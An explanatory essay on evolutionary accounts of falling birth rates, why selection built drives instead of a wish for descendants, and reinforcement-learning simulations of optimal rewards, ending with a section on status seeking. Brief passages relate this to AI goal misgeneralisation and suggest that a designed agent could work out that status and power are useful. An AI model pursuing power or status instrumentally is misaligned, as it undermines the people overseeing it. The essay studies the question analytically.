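Monique Borgerhoff Mulder asked in the title of a 1998 review whether researchers were any closer to an evolutionary explanation of the fall in birth rates. There are now plenty of explanations. Colleran compares them and asks whether low fertility is adaptive according to each one. These are some of the main explanations.

| Explanation | Why people have fewer children | Does it raise genetic fitness? |
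|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | People want sex and status, and contraception separates sex from births | No |
| Investment in skills | Good jobs require long education, so parents spend more on each child | No |
| Protecting the family line | A few well-off children keep the family from losing its position or dying out | Yes |
| Insurance | Parents have spare children when many die, and fewer when most survive | Yes |
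| Less contact with relatives | Relatives encourage births, and modern people spend less time with them | No |
| Copying successful people | People imitate high-status people who gave up children for their position | No |
| Competition between groups | Norms that favour small families help a group to develop and attract migrants | Only for the group |

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, give the most detailed version of the skills-based explanation. Hunter-gatherers need years of practice before they can find as much food as they eat, so parents evolved to invest heavily in what their children learn. In a foraging society all wealth is food. Women conceive more easily when they are well fed and less easily while they are breastfeeding, so their bodies adjust the number of children to suit the family's income without anyone planning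 it.

Money broke this connection. A salary does not make a woman ovulate more often, but it can buy schooling, which leads to a higher salary for the next generation. Parents with 100 units to spend can raise five children if each takes 20, but only two if they come to feel that each needs 50. Forager parents could provide only so much useful training, whereas modern parents can keep spending almost indefinitely. The extra spending once helped children survive and reproduce, but now nearly all of them survive anyway.

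This theory also implies that some people have fewer children than they want, because they spend their twenties on education and work, take longer to choose a partner, and then find that they can no longer conceive easily. Kaplan and colleagues think such delays explain much of the drop below two children per woman. In these cases a low birth rate is a poor guide to how many children people want, although a fitness-maximiser who knew how fertility declines with age would have started earlier. Kaplan and colleagues tested predictions from the theory on a national American survey and on the Albuquerque men, with considerable success, but acknowledge that they did some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

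Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder doubt that concern for children's quality fully explains why people have so few. If people in earlier societies rarely limited births for the sake of their children's prospects, then doing so today isn't just an old strategy applied in new conditions. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some people have no children, since they have no child to invest in. They may be putting their own careers and comfort first. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest studying why people put off having a child in a given year, instead of assuming that they settle on a family size in advance.

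The Swedish results count against the idea that small families protect the family line, which predicts that smaller families eventually have more descendants. They do much less to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Someone who stops at two children to pay for private tuition will leave the same number of grandchildren as someone who stops at two because her colleagues did. Several explanations may also be true at once. Colleran suggests that one cause could have started the decline, another could have spread it through a population, and a third could be keeping birth rates low now.

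### Hunter-gatherers limited their families too

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala points out that people could always limit their families, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. Sexual desire was therefore never enough to produce surviving children, and parents also had to want to keep them. For this reason, he objects to the common account in which evolution gave humans a sex drive and contraception then stopped it from leading to children.

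His examples come from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of how different societies treat children. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family three children and left any others in the jungle. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often became pregnant in brief affairs before settling down with a partner. Two anthropologists recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, 54 of which ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them into their teens. Farmers' children start working early, and farming families are correspondingly larger.

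Sotala infers that evolution gave people several desires, including for sex, children and art, and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. People in rich countries still have these desires and may weigh them much as foragers did. Sotala cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers and less like farmers. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of the people polled neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had children or wanted them.

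These examples show that ancestral humans limited their families, but given Lack's argument, they don't show that people sacrificed descendants for other things they wanted. A mother already carrying one small child may raise more children in total if she gives up a newborn than if she tries to keep both. The same could be true of a young woman with no partner to help her find food. Infanticide under those conditions may have increased people's fitness, much as a kestrel benefits from a smaller brood. In Sweden, where parents could expect nearly every child to survive, having fewer children did mean having fewer descendants.

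A commenter on Sotala's post accepts that people still have the motives that selection gave them, and that sex is only one of the motives that lead to children. But these motives now lead to fewer children than they did in the ancestral environment, and the commenter thinks the argument about AI never claimed more than that. Taboos on infanticide would also have limited how often people practiced it, whereas contraception faces much weaker resistance in most rich countries.

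In reply, Sotala accepts that an agent trained towards a goal in one setting may not pursue it in another. He rejects the stronger claim that humans now do things "completely divorced" from what evolution selected for, and that we should therefore expect a trained agent's behaviour to become unrecognisable. His reason is that most people still want children and work hard to look after them.

The evidence on families supports the weaker claim. The Swedes who had one or two children behaved partly as a fitness-maximiser might, since they put a great deal into raising those children, who did well at school and at work. But having so few children did not give them more descendants in later generations.

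Men's lack of interest in sperm donation is simpler evidence than family size, because the trade-off that Lack described barely applies to it. Donating doesn't reduce what a man can give the children he raises, so a man who wanted to spread his genes would have no reason to limit his donations for their sake.

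## Why did evolution give animals drives instead of a wish to reproduce?

If wanting as many descendants as possible would spread a man's genes, it seems odd that selection hasn't filled the world with men who want that. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, raise a similar puzzle about food. A rational creature could want only offspring and eat because eating helps it have them, but people enjoy food for its own sake, along with warmth, prestige, sex and a good view. Drives are built-in motives to pursue such things for their own sake. Selection would produce drives rather than a single wish to reproduce for several reasons.

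### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal that wanted offspring would have to learn which of its actions lead to them. It could try different actions and see how many young result, but the young arrive months or years later, and there are very few of them.

Suppose a forager can live in either of two valleys. Each year, she has a 30% chance of having a child who survives if she lives in the better valley and a 20% chance if she lives in the other. She spends five years in each and counts her surviving children. After ten years, there is only a 50% chance that she has had more in the better valley, with a 27% chance of a tie and a 23% chance that she has had more in the worse one. By then, much of her fertile life is over. If she had compared how well she ate in the two valleys, she could have decided within a season.

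The economist Arthur Robson describes this small-sample problem in his survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). His model uses a "two-armed bandit", a gambling machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. Each pull yields some food, and food raises the rate at which offspring arrive. A player who judges the levers by food gets information from every pull and, over a long series of pulls, can use a simple rule of thumb to have the most offspring on average, while a player who judges them by offspring will sometimes settle on the wrong lever. In a companion paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that yields the most offspring on average whatever the odds must, in effect, value food according to how fast it produces offspring.

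Birds are good at the food version of this game. In a 1978 experiment that Robson cites, great tits chose between two feeding places with unknown odds. They gave up some food early to explore both, and came within 5% of the best possible total.

### A food that kills one eater in fifty

Learning from other individuals helps, but it fails when a danger is rare. Suppose a berry kills one in fifty people who eat it and doesn't harm the rest. Someone who watches twenty people eat it has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no deaths, so they will probably conclude that the berry is safe. They would need to watch 149 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one death, and they might then blame it on something else.

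Over thousands of lives, a lineage can evolve an aversion to the berry. Suppose every animal comes across the berry once before breeding, and there is plenty of other food. Animals with a variant that makes the berry taste bitter all survive, while 2% of the others die. If 1% of the population carries the variant at first, 99% will carry it after about 450 generations, which is about 450,000 lives in a population of a thousand. No animal has to notice that the berry is dangerous, and those with the variant avoid it only because they dislike the taste.

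The same arithmetic applies to sex. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. At that rate, an animal that had to learn for itself that sex leads to birth would have a 67% chance of seeing no birth from twenty matings. It would also have to connect any birth with a mating months earlier.

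How strongly an animal should fear something depends on whether it can survive its mistakes and learn from them. In an example from Samuelson and Swinkels, a trip through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the traveller notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 eaters in 1,000 and makes all the others ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous per encounter, but survivors never eat it again, so the total risk of death is 0.2%. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe keeps crossing it, and has a 39% chance of dying within 500 trips. This may be why many people fear snakes even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, while few people fear mushrooms.

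### Small changes to old brains

Selection works mostly through small changes, each of which has to help the animal reproduce as soon as it appears. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that drives are easy to adjust in this way. Some animals like steak a little more than others, and if those animals leave more young, the liking grows stronger over the generations. A brain that suddenly understood reproduction and wanted it would be what biologists call a "hopeful monster", a large jump in design that happens to work.

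The order in which parts of the brain evolved also favoured drives. Robson notes that reward centres are in very old brain structures. Electrically stimulating one part of the hypothalamus makes an animal eat, and stimulating another part makes it stop. Deliberate planning depends on the frontal lobes, which became large in humans much more recently. For most of the history of animals, a mutation could make an animal hungrier but couldn't make it want descendants, because the animal had no idea of a descendant.

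By the time humans could form the idea of reproducing, they already had drives that led them to eat, mate and look after their young. A faint wish for descendants would have changed few of their decisions, so selection for it would have been weak.

Genes cannot easily attach a wish to the idea of a descendant, even in a brain that can form the idea. They can connect the taste of sugar to pleasure because taste receptors develop in much the same way in every body. But each child learns what a descendant is from what people say and from seeing families. A mutation that made people want descendants would therefore have to attach pleasure to a concept that isn't in the brain at birth and may be stored quite differently in each person.

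Samuelson and Swinkels also argue that selection can easily adjust a taste for carrots, however complicated the effects of carrots on health. Building a brain that knows from birth about vitamin A and all its effects would require searching a vastly larger set of possible designs. They estimate that a fairly complete description of basic grammar, some of which may be inborn, takes a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do.

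This makes an inborn wish for descendants unlikely, but doesn't rule it out. Genes might approximate the concept through a few reliable cues, such as a baby's cry. Genes may also have given people a wish for status, which is rather abstract too.

### Why not calculate, and why not rely on reflexes?

An animal that wanted to reproduce and had the right concepts would still have to work out what to do. Robson compares this problem to the one faced by the chess program Deep Blue, which could examine every combination of moves only a short way ahead. It then scored the resulting positions by the pieces left on the board and their arrangement. A rook has no value in itself under the rules, but players with an extra rook win more often, so a program that protects its rooks plays better. Similarly, an animal can't predict how a meal will affect its number of grandchildren, but if it values food,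 it only has to plan as far as finding some.

Calculation also takes time. If a mouse had to work out how freezing would affect its future offspring each time it saw a hawk, the hawk would often kill it before it finished.

Reflexes are faster still, but an animal would need a great many of them. Robson shows that an animal choosing between pairs of foods, with 100 foods around it, would need 4,950 instructions to cover every pair, but only 100 values for a scale of how good each food is. The scale also lets the animal find its own way to the food, which helps in situations its ancestors never met.

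There is some evidence that people need feelings as well as understanding to choose well. In an experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues that Robson describes, people drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money on average. Healthy people began to avoid the losing decks before they could explain why. People with damage to one part of the frontal lobes kept drawing from the losing decks even after they understood the problem. Human brains evolved to work with feelings, so the experiment doesn't show that a mind of some other design would need them.

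### How much should an animal like food?

Samuelson and Swinkels model part of this reasoning mathematically. An animal comes across some food and either eats it or leaves it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats the food and q if it leaves it, where p is below 1 because getting the food may be dangerous. The animal doesn't know p or q, so it estimates them from a noisy signal about each.

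Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal and failing is worth 0. The act of eating is worth an extra amount y, whatever happens afterwards. An animal with y = 0 eats only as a means to an end, and an animal with a positive y also likes food. It eats whenever

y + δ > 0

where δ is its estimate of p minus its estimate of q. Selection favours the y that gives the highest chance of surviving to reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this y satisfies

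E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

where Δ is the true difference, p − q, and E stands for the average. In words, on the occasions when the animal is exactly undecided, eating and leaving the food should turn out equally well on average. A y of zero meets this condition only if an animal with no liking for food is right, on average, when it judges the two options to be equal.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The true value of q is always one third, but the animal's signal about q is useless. Its estimates of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average one half, so the animal worries too little about going hungry. The best y is one third. The success rates below follow from these assumptions.

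| | Wants only to survive and reproduce | Also likes food (y = ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the danger of going hungry | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows the danger of going hungry | 55.6% | 50% |

A liking for food helps the ignorant animal by making up for a common mistake, but it harms the well-informed animal, which now eats every time, however dangerous the food is to get. Samuelson and Swinkels give another example in which the animal makes mistakes but its estimates are right on average. The best y still isn't zero, because only the close decisions matter.

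The crucial assumption is that the animal uses one rule to turn every signal into an estimate. If selection could produce a brain that gave each kind of evidence exactly the right weight, a liking for food would be useless. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but use it to represent the more plausible idea that no brain has accurate built-in knowledge for every situation.

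Their result implies that a drive makes up for what an animal doesn't understand, so the drive to do something need not reflect how useful that action is overall. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they don't also need an inborn liking for courtship.

Rayo and Robson show how a drive can combine ancestral experience with what an individual sees. They write as if Nature held information and chose people's preferences, but this is shorthand for selection among variants. In their simplest case, an individual chooses a quantity x, and fitness F falls with the square of the distance between x and the best choice, which nobody knows exactly. The individual has its own estimate of the best choice, and its ancestors' survival has in effect provided another, s. The individual chooses best if its preferences are

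U = F − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − s)²

where λ is the share of weight that the ancestral estimate deserves.

Suppose x is how far away to stay from a bear. A hiker thinks 20 metres is about right, ancestral experience favours 100 metres, and the ancestral estimate is three times as precise. Then λ is three quarters and the extra term has a weight of 3, so the hiker keeps 80 metres away. The hiker feels uneasy any closer, without knowing why. Rayo and Robson observe that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous over a whole trip. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river but hardly ever have one to approach a polar bear, so they benefit from using their own judgement about rivers.

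In both models, the animals still want to reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels fix the value of reproductive success at 1, and note that an animal that placed no value on it would do worse. Rayo and Robson's formula includes fitness itself, F. A man with either set of preferences would like food and fear bears, but he would also want to donate to a sperm bank. The models explain why people want things besides offspring, but not why the wish for offspring as such is so weak. The arguments about small changes and learned concepts matter more for that question, though they have less mathematical support.

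### What do the two views of animals predict?

Biologists have had a lot of success modelling animals as maximisers. Eric Charnov's 1976 "marginal value theorem", which Robson explains, is about when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. A bird in a berry bush finds berries more slowly as it empties the bush. It gets the most food if it leaves when its rate drops to its best possible average for the whole day, including time spent flying between bushes. If that average is ten berries a minute, the bird should leave when its rate in the bush falls to ten.

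The bird has no obvious way of knowing its best possible average. In 1985, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston showed that a bird can learn it over time by following a simple rule of thumb. A biologist can therefore predict what the bird will do by working out what would maximise its food, even though the bird only follows a rule.

Human behavioural ecologists apply this method to people. According to Sterelny (2010), they treat humans as maximisers of fitness rather than of utility. They expect people to adjust to their circumstances in whatever way leaves the most descendants, and they can test this by counting children.

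Tooby and Cosmides, who introduced the term "adaptation-executer", think this is a mistake. Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that selection can't fit an individual's behaviour to its particular situation. It can only preserve mechanisms that worked in earlier lives. In *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), they conclude that when animals behave adaptively today, other than by chance, it is because these mechanisms are operating in conditions like those in which they evolved. For the same reason, they deny that counting people's children in modern societies tests evolutionary hypotheses.

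The two views predict mostly the same behaviour in an environment like the ancestral one, but they differ when the environment changes. According to the LessWrong Wiki, if taste buds maximised fitness, people who got too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. If people act on old drives, they will keep preferring cheeseburgers. The adaptation-executer view also better fits the Swedish families who had one or two children when having more would have left more descendants.

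The adaptation-executer view can become too easy to defend, because almost any harmful behaviour might come from an old mechanism in a new environment. The view is much more informative when a researcher predicts which cue sets off a behaviour. The researcher can then change the cue and see whether the behaviour changes.

A minority view holds that organisms track their own fitness. Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, proposes that every organism contains an internal estimate of its fitness, spread throughout its body. The organism varies its behaviour more when the estimate is low and carries on as before when it is high. In his simulations, populations with this mechanism outcompete populations without it. But the estimate comes from indicators such as nutrients and threats, and he does not suggest that it is deliberate. An animal could have such an estimate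 without wanting descendants, and in a new environment the indicators could stop tracking fitness, just as drives can.

### Cheeseburgers and beer bottles

The taste for sugar and fat is the usual example of mismatch, since putting on twenty pounds before winter no longer saves many lives in rich countries. But not every struggle with temptation is a mismatch. Many people can leave cashews in the cupboard all evening but can't resist a bowl of them on the table. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this difference may have been useful in ancestral conditions. People could judge fairly well whether a particular hunting trip was too dangerous, but were worse at judging whether a famine was coming. It was therefore best for them to follow their own judgement about getting food, but to eat whatever was in front of them.

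The Australian jewel beetle is a clear case in another species. The males fly and the larger females don't, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. A male therefore has to spot a female on the ground. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported seeing males try to mate with discarded "stubbies", which are short brown beer bottles. They suggested that the males were attracted to the colour of the glass and to the way small bumps on it reflected light, much as a beetle's pitted surface does.

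They then put four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their finding that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within half an hour and that six males mounted the bottles in all. All six stayed until the researchers removed them. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

A "supernormal stimulus" is an object that exaggerates a natural cue and triggers a stronger response than the real thing. A beer bottle is far bigger than any beetle, so it may be one. But seeing six males on bottles doesn't show that a male would choose a bottle over a female.

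People who use contraception are much better evidence than the beetles that an evolved agent can understand what selection favoured and still want something else. A beetle that wanted only offspring would still mount the bottle if it mistook the bottle for a female, so its behaviour shows that a cue has stopped working but doesn't show what the beetle wants, if it wants anything. A couple who use a condom know that they won't conceive, and for many couples that is the reason to use one.

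### When would a wish for descendants have worked better?

A wish to reproduce would have worked better for an animal that understood how its actions lead to descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an animal that fully understands causes and probabilities does strictly better if it wants only descendants than if it also wants food and sex. In their example, an animal that knows the danger of going hungry succeeds 55.6% of the time without a liking for food and 50% of the time with one.

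Rayo and Robson find no such advantage. In their model, a creature with well-adjusted drives makes the same choices as one that wants only offspring and has all its ancestors' information. The results differ because Rayo and Robson let drives fit the ancestral information perfectly, while Samuelson and Swinkels give their animal one fixed liking to correct errors of many sizes. Real drives probably fit the information less than perfectly, so full understanding would have had some value. But no ancestral animal had it, and partial understanding could be worse than none if it led a creature to ignore a useful fear.

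Samuelson and Swinkels also mention that human brains use a lot of energy and require a long childhood, and that some mothers die in childbirth because babies' heads are so large. A creature that replaced its drives with calculation would bear these burdens before it gained anything, whereas hunger can get an animal to eat without a large brain.

Drives may lose their advantage over a wish to reproduce when the environment changes faster than drives can evolve. Rayo and Robson concede that their mechanism may no longer be the best one under modern conditions, and mention contraception as an example. People today know what causes pregnancy, which foods are poisonous and how long they are likely to be fertile. A man with that knowledge and a strong wish for descendants could use sperm banks to have far more of them than his drives alone would produce. But sperm banks have existed for only a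 few generations, and even the aversion to the poisonous berry took about 450 generations to spread.

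## What happens when a fitness score chooses the drives of an artificial agent?

In a computer simulation, researchers can build the same artificial agent many times with different drives, let each version live out a simulated life, and compare the versions by a score that stands in for fitness. Nobody can do this with apes, which would mean giving one population a wish for descendants and another a taste for fruit, then counting their grandchildren.

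### The optimal reward problem

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Designers usually reward the result they want. In a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise them to use the reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate the designer's score from the agent's reward. A fitness function F gives one score to the agent's whole life, while a reward function R gives the agent rewards from moment to moment. F is the selection criterion, and R plays the part of the agent's drives. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function whose agent has the highest fitness on average:

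R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

Here h is the complete history of one agent that learned from R, and E is the average over chance events and the worlds where the agent might live. "Argmax" means the R that makes this average largest.

The candidate rewards always include a fitness-based one, which gives the agent points exactly when its fitness rises. If fitness is the number of children, for example, the agent gets one point for each birth. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based reward.

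### A bird that eats more when it likes variety

In one of Singh and colleagues' simulated worlds, a bird lives on a grid of nine squares. Each of the three rows is a dead-end corridor, and a worm lies at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can move in four directions or eat, but it can't see a worm until it is on the same square. Its life lasts 10,000 steps, and each worm it eats adds one to its fitness.

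The bird records what each action led to in each situation, then plans the actions that look best according to these records. But it assumes that its current situation contains all the relevant information, so it ignores which corridors it has just searched.

Singh and colleagues gave the bird rewards of this form:

R = β_F · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. A positive β_c rewards the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. The researchers searched for the pair of weights that led to the most worms, and averaged the results over 200 simulated lives.

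| Reward | β_F (eating) | β_c (variety) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird acts at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird with the fitness-based reward eats about one worm in its life. After that meal, its only record of food is from the place it has just emptied, so it keeps going back. No new worm can appear there until the bird has eaten one somewhere else.

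The bird with the best reward eats about 376 times as many worms as the other bird, although it cares much more about variety than about worms. It earns 0.94 for an action it last took 20 steps ago and only 0.147 for having eaten. It plans just as poorly as the other bird, but because it likes variety, it keeps going through all the corridors.

Much of the 376-fold gap comes from how badly this particular planner gets stuck. A designer could also have helped the fitness-based bird by making it sometimes act at random, since even a bird that only acts at random eats 60 worms. The bird with the best reward still eats nearly seven times as many. Singh and colleagues included the variety term because they expected it to help, so the result shows that such a drive can be useful, but not that evolution would necessarily have found it.

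Another of their worlds has two boxes of food. A closed box always contains food, but once the agent opens it, the agent has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in this world. In the version with empty boxes, the best one rewarded eating and penalised hunger, but the hunger penalty dropped from 0.05 to 0.01 while a box was half open. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and by the time food appeared it had learned where they were and how to reach them. Some other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but those agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat. Singh and colleagues think the textbook advice is still sound for designers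 who choose rewards by hand, since agents often learn to collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the final goal.

In both worlds, the best reward function still rewarded eating, which was what the fitness score counted. So, like the economists' models of drives, these simulations don't explain why people's wish for offspring as such is so weak. They also make fitness easy to learn from, because the agent notices at once when it has eaten.

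### What happens as the agent's limits disappear?

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the best reward differs from the designer's goal because the agent is limited. To test this, they let the bird always see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. They then searched for the best reward at each planning depth.

A bird that can't plan acts at random, so its reward makes no difference. A bird that can plan eight steps ahead can always work out how to reach the worm, so a reward for worms alone works as well as any other. Between these extremes, a liking for variety helps. In some cases it helped the bird at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

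They also tested agents with other limits. One world, the Dark Room, has two dark squares that the agent can't tell apart. An agent that wants only worms keeps walking into the dark and coming out on the same side, because it predicts from its records that it will sometimes come out on the other. Another world has a fan that blows the agent away from the worm. In the agent's model of the world, its movements don't depend on where the worm is, so it keeps trying to push past the fan. In both worlds, the best reward includes a penalty for being in places where the agent's predictions are often wrong. The agent then takes the longer way round, and in the Dark Room an observer might think it was afraid of the dark.

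| World | Worms only | Best reward found | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors with a hidden worm | 0.1 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark Room | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 335 | 806 | 826 |

These figures are worms eaten per 10,000 steps. The runs lasted 200,000 steps, so the corridor figures differ from those in the earlier experiment. In the corridors, the benchmark is an agent that remembers which corridors it has searched. In the other two worlds, it is the best agent that avoids the troublesome squares.

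The agent with a memory gets no bonus for variety, yet it eats about 55% more worms than the forgetful agent with the best reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits never needs a reward that differs from its designer's goal. They don't prove this in general, but it fits Samuelson and Swinkels's result that an animal with full understanding does best if it wants only descendants.

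Agents are also limited by short lives. In the world with the boxes, they usually die before learning the best way to behave. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead to fitness-maximising behaviour if the agent had a long enough life in an unchanging world, adequate senses and a suitable learning method. But the fitness score covers the whole life, including early mistakes, so an agent that learns faster can still score higher.

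### Letting births and deaths choose the drives

In the simulations so far, researchers chose the rewards by testing candidates against a score. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Their creatures live among plants, trees, walls and carnivores, and each has two small neural networks. An action network decides what the creature does, and its inherited starting weights change as the creature learns. An evaluation network rates how good the creature's current situation is, using inherited weights that stay fixed for life.

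A creature becomes more likely to repeat an action if its evaluation score rises afterwards, and less likely if the score falls. No one specifies what it should value, so if its evaluation network gives high scores to being near carnivores, it will learn to approach them and probably leave few offspring. Ackley and Littman found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

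Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the original study for omitting learning rates, code and statistical tests in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They rebuilt its simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping each trial when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested short lists of if-then rules in place of the neural networks.

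| Agents | Average survival, neural networks | Average survival, rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 steps | 1,277 steps |
| Learning only | 1,015 steps | 1,149 steps |
| Evolution only | 837 steps | 1,013 steps |

The combination did best with both designs, as in the original study. But among the neural agents, inheritance added only about 60 steps to learning alone. Neural agents with fixed weights, which neither learned nor evolved, lasted 905 steps. Learning alone therefore added about 110 steps, which evolved drives can't explain. Survival times don't show which situations the evaluation networks came to rate highly.

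Good evaluation networks were fairly easy to evolve in Ackley and Littman's simulation. Batali and Grundy (1996) note in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the networks received the creature's health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities determined which creatures died and which reproduced. A network could do well just by giving high scores to high health and energy.

Batali and Grundy removed this help. Their agents live in abstract worlds with sixteen states, and nothing marks which features of a state affect fitness. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations of their actions. The evaluations tended to be systematically distorted, and many of the distortions made the agents behave more adaptively, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn. These agents are closer to the human case than the bird is, because no researcher wrote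 the distortions into a list of candidate rewards.

Learning can also work against reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that individual learning counteracted evolution in a simulated population until they added a reward that agents always received for mating, which they compared to an orgasm. With this reward, learning kept a population alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction. An agent that learns from what benefits it personally may have little reason to mate, so it probably needs a sex drive more than an agent that acts only on reflex does.

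Selection can also work without rewards. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes research at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which simulated agents evolved intelligent behaviour without explicit goals or reward signals. One of the simulated worlds has more than a million squares and 10,000 agents. It may not make much sense to ask whether such agents' drives match the selection criterion, since they may have nothing that works like a drive.

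### Moving the agent to another world

The reward that wins the search is the best candidate for the worlds the designer searched over. To test rewards in other worlds, Sorg and colleagues swapped the best rewards for the Dark Room and the fan. In the fan's world, the agent ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps with the Dark Room's reward and 806 with the fan world's own best reward. The opposite swap made almost no difference. They call this a small and preliminary illustration that a reward can suit more than one world. But the two worlds are quite alike, because each contains one spot that the agent can't predict but can walk around.

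The same kind of drive could become a handicap in a less similar world. Suppose someone moves the variety-loving bird to corridors where a new worm always appears in the same square as the last. A bird that wanted only worms would find this square, stay there, and eat a worm at almost every step. The variety-loving bird would get a reward of only 0.147 per step by staying, because repeating an action brings no reward for variety. It could get about 0.94 per step by wandering, so it would leave. From outside, this would look like goal misgeneralisation, although the designer deliberately rewarded variety.

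The drive could also become a handicap if the world stayed the same and the bird became cleverer. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their results show what a designer should choose for a more capable agent, not what happens when an agent becomes more capable but keeps its old reward. If the bird gained a perfect memory and kept its old weights, it would use its memory mainly to find more variety. Similarly, humans came to understand reproduction but kept their old drives.

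A designer can try to prevent this by continuing to adjust the reward. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that does this using the agent's experience during its lifetime. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) also updates rewards over time, for worlds where the behaviour needed for survival may change considerably. But a designer needs a score that still measures their goal in the new world to tell whether a change to the reward is an improvement.

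## Why do people seek status and power, and would designed agents seek them too?

People devote much of the effort they could put into having more children to their standing among other people. They want status partly because selection built in a wish for it, and partly because it brings money, help and influence, which are useful for almost anything a person might want. Some AI researchers expect machines to be free of this ambition because they have no ancestors who competed for rank, but a machine could still work out that status is useful.

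### Did high-status men have more children?

Selection could favour a wish for status only if status went with reproduction. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies and found that it did among men in these societies. The paper defines status as relative access to things that other group members also want, especially deference or admiration from others. The studies measured it by physical strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence.

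The overall effect was 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. An effect this small is almost the same as a correlation, so status accounts for about 4% of the variation in men's reproductive success. The effect for male rank and mating success in other primates is 0.80, which corresponds to about 44% of the variation.

| What higher status went with | Polygynous societies | Monogamous societies |
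|---|---|---|
| More surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| More births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| More wives or affairs, or earlier marriage | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Younger, healthier or more productive wives | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Fewer child deaths | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The number of surviving children is the closest measure of fitness. Status matters about a third less for this number in monogamous societies, partly because men there differ less in how many wives they have and how long they stay married.

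Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that status was linked to having more children about as strongly among foragers as among farmers, even though many foraging groups share their meat and gang up on anyone who tries to dominate them. The effect was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow food in garden plots and 0.18 among farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results. If ancient foragers were like recent ones, status has gone with having more children for most of human history.

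Selection can shape a species even through an effect as weak as 0.19. If a variant makes men slightly keener on status and gives its carriers 1% more surviving children than other men, the simple formula for selection predicts that its share will rise from 1% to 99% in about 920 generations. That is about 23,000 years, less than a tenth of the time humans have existed.

The studies measured the status men had reached, not how much they wanted it. A strong, healthy man may have both high status and many children without caring about his rank. Still, if high rank itself brought men wives and allies, men who wanted it enough to work for it would usually have benefited.

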